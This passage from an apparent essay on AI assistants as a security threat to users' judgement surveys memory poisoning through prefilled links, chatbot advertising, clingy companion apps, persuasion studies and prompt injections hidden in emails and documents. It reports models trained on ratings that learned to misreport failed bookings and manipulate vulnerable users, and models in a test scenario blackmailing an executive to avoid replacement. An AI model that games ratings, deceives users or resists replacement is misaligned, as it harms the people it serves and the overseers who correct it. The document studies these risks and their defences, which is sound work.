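Every case involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers". The firms may well have considered this ordinary marketing, and a recipe site is entitled to call itself trustworthy. But the user hears the claim later from her assistant rather than from the site, apparently as the assistant's own opinion, so she has no reason to discount it as she would an advertisement.

Microsoft counted attempts, and it gives no figure for how many assistants stored the sentence or how many recommendations changed. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions on a poisoned assistant's recommendation is hypothetical. It also found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The evidence justifies including these companies in a threat model because it shows that they are willing to try, but it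 doesn't show how many users they have reached.

Microsoft's fixes for its own assistant, Copilot, include filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside material, and letting users view and delete stored memories. Microsoft also advises security teams to search email and chat for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but this search misses prompts that use other words. Few people will think to review their assistant's memories. Separating the user's instructions from outside material is hard because the planted request arrives in the user's own message box after she clicks the link. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation, but a poisoned assistant might produce a good argument for the planted company. A stricter provider could refuse to store anything from a prefilled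 message until the user had read and confirmed it.

*SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, describes other outsiders, including people who prompt the agent as any user might, people who control content it may read, and supply-chain attackers, who compromise components it depends on. The companies in Microsoft's report needed a user to click, and they left a memory that the user could find. A supply-chain attacker who altered the model itself could bias its advice to every user without leaving a memory to delete.

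### Advertising in assistants

A provider that runs its own assistant can manipulate users without planting anything in it, and advertising gives it a reason to do so.

Chatbot advertising became a large business in 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024. By January 2026, ads had also appeared in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay by a security expert and a data scientist. In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more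 than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries and adds that there were only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it promised that ads wouldn't influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that advertisers couldn't read anyone's chats (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It does use the current conversation, past chats and earlier clicks to choose which ad to show. During the test it kept ads away from conversations on health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. This doesn't necessarily break the earlier promise, because OpenAI could accept those advertisers and still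 keep ads out of conversations on health. But it does show how easily the company can revise its own policy.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model interprets the chat and selects candidate ads, an auction determines placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The ad then appears below the reply. The system that writes the reply shares no models or code with the advertising system.

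*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that this separation matters a great deal, if it holds. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked readers whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column below shows the average share of a reader's guesses that were right, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

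| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

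Listing sponsored books first in the chatbot made no significant difference compared with search, but readers chose them much more often when the model argued for them. An ad in a separate box under an unaffected answer is therefore much less worrying than a model instructed to sell. Labels are a weaker safeguard, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. The chatbot that hid its intent was less persuasive, but readers still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with search, and hardly any could tell which books it had promoted. A provider that feared exposure more than it wanted sales might choose a chatbot that hides its intent.

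The stakes were low, and some of the model's arguments may have been good. When the researchers offered readers a dollar in place of their book, roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had argued for the sponsored books. The readers' choices therefore probably did them little harm. The stronger objection is to the process, because most readers didn't know that the chatbot was promoting books for someone else.

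In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. These agents are closer to the chatbot that argues than to the ad box under the answer. Users can know who is paying, but that may not protect them, since the readers who saw labels could know it too.

In January OpenAI had also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes the promise and thinks a company that makes money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that users can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short prompt, but that educating users doesn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products.

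### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer people an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, all of which bring in more when people spend longer in the app. Their providers therefore have a financial interest in keeping users in the app after they say goodbye.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer collections. They then audited the six most-downloaded companion apps by having the language model GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say it was leaving. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers classified the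 replies.

In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

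To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. If the companion replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages. If it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics in the experiment also kept people longer than the plain goodbye, though by less. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept chatting, but enjoyment didn't. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

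A minute and a half is not much time, and "What is it?" is a reasonable reply to a companion that says it has one more thing to tell the user. Whether the companion's line is manipulative seems to depend on whether it has anything to tell. "I exist solely for you" is more clearly manipulative because it makes an ordinary departure look cruel.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and judged the fictional company behind it. Readers were more inclined to quit the app, complain about it to others and hold the company liable when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm or pleaded with her not to go. They rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but didn't blame the company more for it. The most effective tactic therefore hurts the company least, so customers can't be relied on to discipline the company for using it.

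De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from something else, and whether the designers know about them. Revenue alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five apps, while Replika had no ads and a rate of 31%. Users write many of the characters on some of these apps, so some of the clinginess may come from another user's idea of a romantic character. A provider that learns of the behaviour and keeps it is a different actor from one that has never checked for it, but an outsider who sees only the replies can't tell which kind of provider is responsible.

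### Training that rewards what users like

The assistant that called the café plan brilliant showed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy even if nobody wants it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models learned to do whatever earned a good rating, such as claiming that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

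This result is a problem for anyone who judges a model by averages. In a trial with 1,000 users, 980 would have nothing to complain about, and the other 20 might give the highest ratings. But the experiment used another model to simulate the users, so it couldn't show what ratings real people would give.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, provided some evidence about real users the following April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),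 on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses on several scales, such as correctness, safety and how much users like them, and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

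Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then rewards flattery, even though nobody decided that flattery is good and the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

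The update also got through OpenAI's checks. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it now calls the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about harm by "a malicious user". In that threat model, the user is the attacker, but here the user needed protection, and even the people who pressed the thumbs-up button weren't attacking anyone.

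The incident fits the earlier definition of a security failure fairly well. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, and training then pushed the model to break that rule. But the description didn't forbid sycophancy, and if OpenAI had meant the rule to hold after training, it would presumably have tested the model for sycophancy.

OpenAI's response resembled engineering more than moral reflection. Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first statement relatively thin, compared its second to a good postmortem after a service outage. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. The developer should provide this defence, because users can't inspect the training and many of them liked the result. However, a test that averages over users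 could miss a model that flatters only a few vulnerable people.

### A model with an end of its own

When an AI companion begs a user to stay, its persona and its provider's revenue are likelier explanations than a goal of its own. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation. Models can deceive and steer people, but it remains conjecture that assistants in everyday use manipulate people for their own ends.

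If a model did manipulate users to pursue its own agenda, its messages might look just like those of a model that had learned to chase ratings. Some defences don't require knowing which kind of model it is. For example, a bank that confirms a large transfer directly with the customer protects her in either case.

### Can a provider name itself as the adversary?

Microsoft defines memory poisoning as an external actor injecting unauthorised instructions into an assistant's memory. The hidden line in the insurance case fits this definition if it entered through a button on a website, and Microsoft's guidance includes a way for security staff to search for it. The definition doesn't cover a provider that puts the same line in the assistant's standing instructions under a contract with the insurer, because the provider isn't external and its own rules authorise the line. The log would show an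 ordinary configuration, even though the traveller would get the same biased recommendation.

Researchers often assume that the model's provider can be trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) assumes that the model and its system messages are trustworthy and looks for attacks in data from elsewhere. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) treats the owner of an AI agent as the defender and rules out an attacker who colludes with the model's provider. These assumptions are sensible for the problems the papers study, because an engineer has to trust some part of a system to build anything. But anyone who uses such a threat model to study manipulation has assumed from the start that the provider isn't the manipulator.

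An AI provider can, to some extent, include itself in its threat model. Just as banks plan for dishonest clerks, it could treat its advertising department as a possible attacker on its answers. OpenAI's separation of its advertising and answer systems looks like a precaution of this kind, although the benefit that EconoTimes describes is that a fault on the advertising side doesn't delay replies. Such a separation can stop a sales manager from interfering with answers, but not the chief executive, who has authority over both systems and can order them connected. Executives would also have to approve any threat model that names the company as the adversary, even though they would be the suspects.

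Outsiders could write the threat model instead. De Freitas and colleagues show how much outsiders can learn by posing as users, and a regulator could repeat their audit every month. But they could only count manipulative replies, not tell who was responsible for them. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. An outside team would need that access, and it wouldn't be truly independent if the provider could withdraw it.

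Services can also be built so that they don't need to trust the company. *I-HITL* (2026) assumes that an attacker or a misaligned model has completely taken over the platform. A person can reach an outside service, such as her bank, only through that platform, and the service has to work out whether she saw and approved the message it received. A design that could do this should also work if the platform's owner had corrupted it, because the guarantee doesn't depend on why the platform was corrupted. The person may be dishonest too, since someone who regrets an order could blame the assistant for it.

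That would stop an assistant from buying insurance without the traveller's approval. It wouldn't help if the assistant invented a deadline and she then approved the purchase herself, because the insurer would receive a genuine approval that doesn't show what led her to give it.

Changing the provider's incentives would also help. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* suggests, among other measures, publicly run AI models, a ban on advertising dangerous products and mandatory disclosure of paid endorsements. Disclosure alone is probably the least effective of these, given how little labels protected the book buyers. A public model would remove the commercial motive, but governments have their own reasons to influence people, so a public model would need a threat model too.

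An easier step would be for the provider to log every instruction that favours a third party, whether it came from a website, an advertiser or the provider's own sales team, and judge each by whether the user knew about it and agreed. The insurer's line would then produce the same log entry whoever wrote it. The provider could still leave out its own instructions, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check the log against what the model received.

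## Attack surface: the routes by which an assistant reaches a user's judgement

An assistant can affect a person's judgement only through what it shows them, tells them or asks them to approve. When the traveller shops for insurance, the attack surface includes these messages, anything that shapes them before they reach her, and the habits that make her likely to accept them. A seller who wants her business can target any of these.

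A bank can shrink its attack surface by closing a service that few customers use. It is harder to close a route to a user's judgement, because good advice arrives by the same routes as manipulation. If an assistant can't remember a man's nut allergy, it can't exploit his fear of a reaction, but it also can't warn him that satay sauce contains peanuts. Before narrowing a route, a provider needs to know how much influence passes through it and how much help users would lose.

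### The assistant's side and the person's side

Each feature of an assistant in the table can exploit some ordinary human tendency.

| Feature of the assistant | How someone could misuse it | Tendency it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Plant a "preference" that resurfaces weeks later | Trust in what looks like one's own earlier choice |
| Personal data | Pick the argument or the moment that suits this user | Worries and wishes she has confided |
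| Persona | Speak as a devoted friend or an expert | Loneliness, deference to authority |
| Reply length and speed | Send more claims than she can check | Trust in fluent, detailed answers |
| Interface | Put the sponsored option first, or make "yes" the biggest button | Haste and habit |
| Requests for approval | Slip a purchase in among a dozen routine confirmations | Haste and tiredness |
| Repeated contact | Return to the same point week after week | Familiarity and attachment |

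Most of these features do little by themselves. A devoted persona may mean nothing to an accountant who wants a spreadsheet fixed, but a great deal to a widower who talks to nobody else. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites evidence that lonelier people tend to see chatbots as more human and to trust them more. It also points out that an assistant with memory changes along with its user, so the chatbot in her 500th conversation differs from the one in her tenth. A tester who opens a fresh account won't see those changes. *CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) divides the threats differently, into informational, semantic and stylistic ones. This division is useful because a reply can mislead through its tone even if its facts are right.

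Some of a user's weaknesses don't depend on any feature of the assistant. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

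### Which routes change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the assistant's side. In three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a set position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses on 707 issues and compared them with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinion by about nine points, and some changes to the set-up raised that figure.

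| What the researchers varied | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
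| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal data made the least difference, despite years of worry about messages tailored to individual voters. But the models received only a person's initial opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political details. A companion app can have much more information, such as what a user has told it about her divorce, so the result doesn't show that personal data is harmless in general.

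The differences between models matter for security because a provider can change this part of the surface without users noticing. The two versions of GPT-4o were of similar size and differed in their later training. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

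Facts seem to be the main way an assistant persuades people. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as canvassers do, worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the models that used more facts also got more of them wrong. When the later GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

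A person can't produce facts nearly as fast as an AI can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

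The AI then had to write short replies at human speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Because the replies became both shorter and slower, the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

An assistant's influence may not depend on length alone. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of effect when the model roughly halved the length of its replies. The short replies still contained about two-thirds as many claims, whereas the slowed-down AI in the other study made only a third as many. The model in *Just the Facts* became much less effective when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. If influence depends on the number of claims, the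 two studies are consistent, and a provider that shortens its assistant's replies without cutting claims won't reduce its influence much.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Trust in fluent answers is therefore a weakness that an attacker can exploit without special knowledge of the user.

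When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation is thus more dangerous when it leads to a purchase than when it only changes an opinion, because the user may not get the money back when the persuasion wears off.

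### Covert and open persuasion

In these experiments the model argued openly for a position, though people didn't always know they were talking to an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what people fear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

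A security policy that forbids only covert influence would ban the chatbot that moved people by one point but permit the one that moved them by 21.

Perhaps that's as it should be, since people can examine an open argument and reject it. But nobody can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes, and a conversation full of false ones misrepresents information, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as a mark of manipulation. So a provider needs rules about both accuracy and concealment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an accuracy rule can work. Models with permission to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but telling them to give only accurate information sharply reduced their power to raise it. The rule would do less against the insurer, which could probably say a dozen true things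 about its policy and leave out the exclusions.

The gap between one point and 21 probably exaggerates the weakness of covert influence. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, while the open one had a whole conversation to make its case. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade. Political opinions also differ from purchases. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, even the chatbot that hid its intent sold far more sponsored books than a search engine did.

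Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of large effects outside experiments. These are good reasons for calm about election campaigns, but they are less reassuring for the traveller, who already gave the seller her attention by asking her assistant about insurance.

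### Deference and attachment in real conversations

Experiments in which paid participants chat for 15 minutes can't show what happens to people who confide in an assistant for months. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to classify them without exposing users' text. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. This is broader than manipulation because it also includes cases such as a man who asks the assistant to write every text message to his girlfriend and sends them unchanged.

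Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Counting moderate cases too, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Flattery was the most common source of false beliefs. In some conversations, the assistant agreed that technical glitches and chance meetings proved a conspiracy against the user, who then returned with more evidence of the same kind.

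The study also rated four conditions in the user: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The more severe these were, the more often a conversation carried a risk. They were also associated with more signs that the risk had come true, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. These associations were strongest for treating the assistant as an authority and emotional attachment.

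This supports including deference and loneliness on the map, but it doesn't show that they cause the harm. A crisis, for example, may lead someone both to defer to the assistant and to look for reassurance that she is right. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a user whose attachment grew over months. The classifier was imprecise too. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

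In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. This suggests that we can't rely on users to report conversations that may weaken their judgement.

### Ways to shrink the surface

The measures that people propose for narrowing these routes have very uneven support.

**Limits on memory.** The small effect of personal data in the 2025 experiments suggests that an assistant with a poor memory would argue about politics almost as persuasively as one with a good memory. Better reasons to limit memory are the memory poisoning that Microsoft reported and the possibility that memory deepens users' attachment. A provider could address memory poisoning by controlling what gets into memory, which would take less away from users than a general limit.

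A pause before an important approval could give the traveller time to look up the midnight deadline on the insurer's website. The contest with the debaters offers some indirect support, since people who had longer between the slowed-down AI's messages may have thought of more objections. An hour's wait would do little to weaken the influence itself, because 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. The pause therefore has to prompt the user to check something, preferably outside the conversation. It should also be rare, because someone who has to wait before every trivial approval will learn to click through them all.

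**Labels.** The "Sponsored" labels in the book-buying experiment made no significant difference to what people chose. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result for labels that identify a text as AI-written. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, policy messages moved opinion by almost ten points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most people believed the label. Tomaino's studies suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI could even make them easier to persuade. Labels may still be worth having, because people have a right to know who paid for advice, but a provider shouldn't count them as a strong defence.

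**Warnings.** Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning shown to people before a conversation about politics with a language model. It said that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who saw a warning changed their views about 48% less than those who didn't. Telling them which side the model would take made no significant difference, and the warning didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

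The 48% reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because there was little persuasion to prevent. People read the warning just before the conversation, and they might stop noticing it after seeing it many times. It isn't clear why this warning worked when the warning and labels in the book experiment didn't. Perhaps people want to defend their political opinions but are happy to take a suggestion when choosing a novel.

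The timing of a warning may matter too. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking AI avatars, cites research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when warned at the right moment. An assistant could show such a warning when it recommends a product from a company that pays the assistant's provider.

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson on 151 American adults. It taught them to work out their own view of a problem before asking an AI, and to check important information with an independent source before acting. A control group had a three-minute lesson on passwords, backups and software updates. Everyone then took the same 18-question quiz. The first group scored 65.3% and the control group 57.4%, a difference of between one and two questions.

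The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence about manipulation. People took the quiz straight after the lesson and never faced a live assistant that was trying to persuade them. On questions without a single right answer, people earned points for applying the protocol's principles, which only one group had just learned. When Aydin split the quiz into five topics, the improvement was statistically significant for only two, and awareness of AI-driven threats, the topic closest to spotting manipulation, wasn't one of them. The trial shows that people can absorb a simple rule in three minutes. A convincing test would have to check whether they still follow it a month later, when an assistant is trying to persuade them.

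### Whether this blames the user

Aydin calls people "Firewall Zero", the first line of defence against AI-enabled threats. He means this as a compliment, to replace the old complaint that people are the weakest link in security. But a firewall that lets an attack through has failed, so if the traveller is a firewall, believing the false deadline becomes her mistake, and the provider can point to the lesson it gave her. The term "attack surface" can also suggest that she is what needs fixing, because engineers normally fix the weaknesses they find, and here those include her loneliness and her trust.

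Researchers who study how people use security tools recommend, based on their work on passwords, changing the system before trying to change the user. If employees write their passwords on sticky notes because they have to invent a new one every month, their employer should drop the monthly change before booking more training. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that can check a claimed deadline against an insurer's price list should do so rather than teach travellers to be suspicious of deadlines. Mapping users' weaknesses needn't mean blaming them, just as a hospital can clean rooms more carefully for patients who catch infections easily without blaming those patients.

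The persuasion experiments support this order. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience. The instruction that kept models from promoting conspiracy theories required no effort from users.

However, changing the system before training users assumes that whoever controls the system wants to protect them. A companion app that earns more when people stay has little reason to make its characters say a plain goodbye. For its users, a warning from a school, a doctor or a friend may be the only protection that doesn't depend on the company. Training is worth giving in such cases even though users shouldn't need it, but the company has no right to cite that training in its own defence.

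## Confidentiality, integrity and availability applied to a user's mind

Engineers securing a database start from the CIA triad, which aims to ensure that nobody reads, alters or blocks the data without permission. Huang and Zhu apply these aims to a person's thinking, which they describe as a flow of information in which someone perceives a thing, attends to part of it, holds that part in memory, reasons about it and acts. Confidentiality then means that no one observes this flow without permission. Integrity means that no one has manipulated it to produce biased actions, and availability means that it keeps working normally.

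The table applies their scheme to an assistant's users. Manipulation can damage any of the three, but so can other things.

| Aim | What it protects in a person | Damage through manipulation | Damage without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | What she thinks, feels and intends | A companion feigns affection to learn her income | A provider passes her worries on to an employer |
| Integrity | Beliefs and choices that she reaches by her own reasoning | An invented deadline makes her buy | The assistant misreads a price list and misinforms her |
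| Availability | Her attention and her capacity to decide | The assistant repeats an offer until she is too tired to refuse | The assistant buries a simple answer in ten paragraphs |

### What an assistant can draw out

Assistants can learn a great deal about their users without tricking them. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that chatbots build detailed profiles from everyday conversations. For example, an assistant can infer that a woman is probably pregnant if she asks about nausea, bigger flats and parental leave, even if she never says so.

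Security theory has trouble with this kind of leak. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) presents an otherwise very general theory that leaves out breaches where someone infers what he isn't allowed to know from what he is. The woman chose to send each of her messages, so no single message is the breach. Huang and Zhu's own example is phishing, where a con artist poses as a trusted organisation to collect confidential information. But a password isn't a process of thought, and the con artist obtains it by first manipulating the victim's beliefs.

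An assistant can also use what it already knows about someone to manipulate him. Keeping his secrets from outsiders doesn't prevent this. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and lets users switch off personalisation or delete their ad data, but it still matches ads to chats. A man who asks for recipes for one after a separation might see an ad for meal kits, although the meal-kit company learns nothing about him. Whether the ad manipulates him depends on its content.

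Confidentiality protects people from surveillance and denies manipulators personal information they could exploit. That information may not be a manipulator's most important tool, since it added little to political persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A rule limiting what an assistant may use personal information for would probably help users more than a rule requiring secrecy. For example, an assistant could use its knowledge of a user's nut allergy to warn them about satay sauce, but not to sell them life insurance.

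### Beliefs and choices

Integrity comes much closer to manipulation. Huang and Zhu's examples of a breach are spreading misinformation and manipulating people's beliefs through techniques such as gaslighting. However, their definition depends on whether someone has manipulated the thinking process, so we can't use it to define manipulation.

Engineers can check a file's integrity by comparing it with a good copy, but there is no good copy of a traveller's opinions about insurance, and she consulted the assistant because she wanted to improve them. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) quotes a definition of integrity as guarding against "improper" modification, so applying it to a mind requires deciding which changes are improper. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) gives a baseline rule for computers that untrusted components must not flow into trusted ones. This rule is too strict for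 people, who learn from strangers and sometimes from advertisements.

Checking facts doesn't solve the problem either, since true statements can manipulate people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites users who reported that ChatGPT nudged them towards buying a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct if the programme exists and costs what the assistant says.

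### Attention and the capacity to decide

People have limited attention, and an attacker can exhaust it. Huang and Zhu recall that in April 2011, a flood of hostile traffic kept Sony's security staff so busy that they overlooked the theft of 77 million PlayStation customers' details. An assistant could do something similar to a shopper by hiding a policy's exclusions in a long, friendly summary.

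Most things that use up attention are just tiresome. Overload counts as manipulation only when it helps produce the decision, as it would if an insurer put the exclusions on page nine because buyers stop reading at page three. Availability covers this kind of manipulation, but it misses manipulation that saves attention. For example, a box that the insurer has ticked in advance works partly because it spares the traveller a choice.

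Defences also use up the user's attention. Huang and Zhu warn that protection reduces efficiency and ease of use, which is another reason to keep confirmation screens rare.

### Aydin's two additions

Researchers also apply the triad to the assistant, which can make their work look more relevant to users than it is. Rehberger sorts prompt injections by the damage they do to an AI system. In one case, a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise the email. That reduced Copilot's availability, but the recipient could still read the email and think about it. In another, hidden text made the AI features in Google Docs produce a scam message asking the user to call a phone number. Rehberger classes this as a loss of the system's integrity, but it threatens the user's integrity only if she believes the message.

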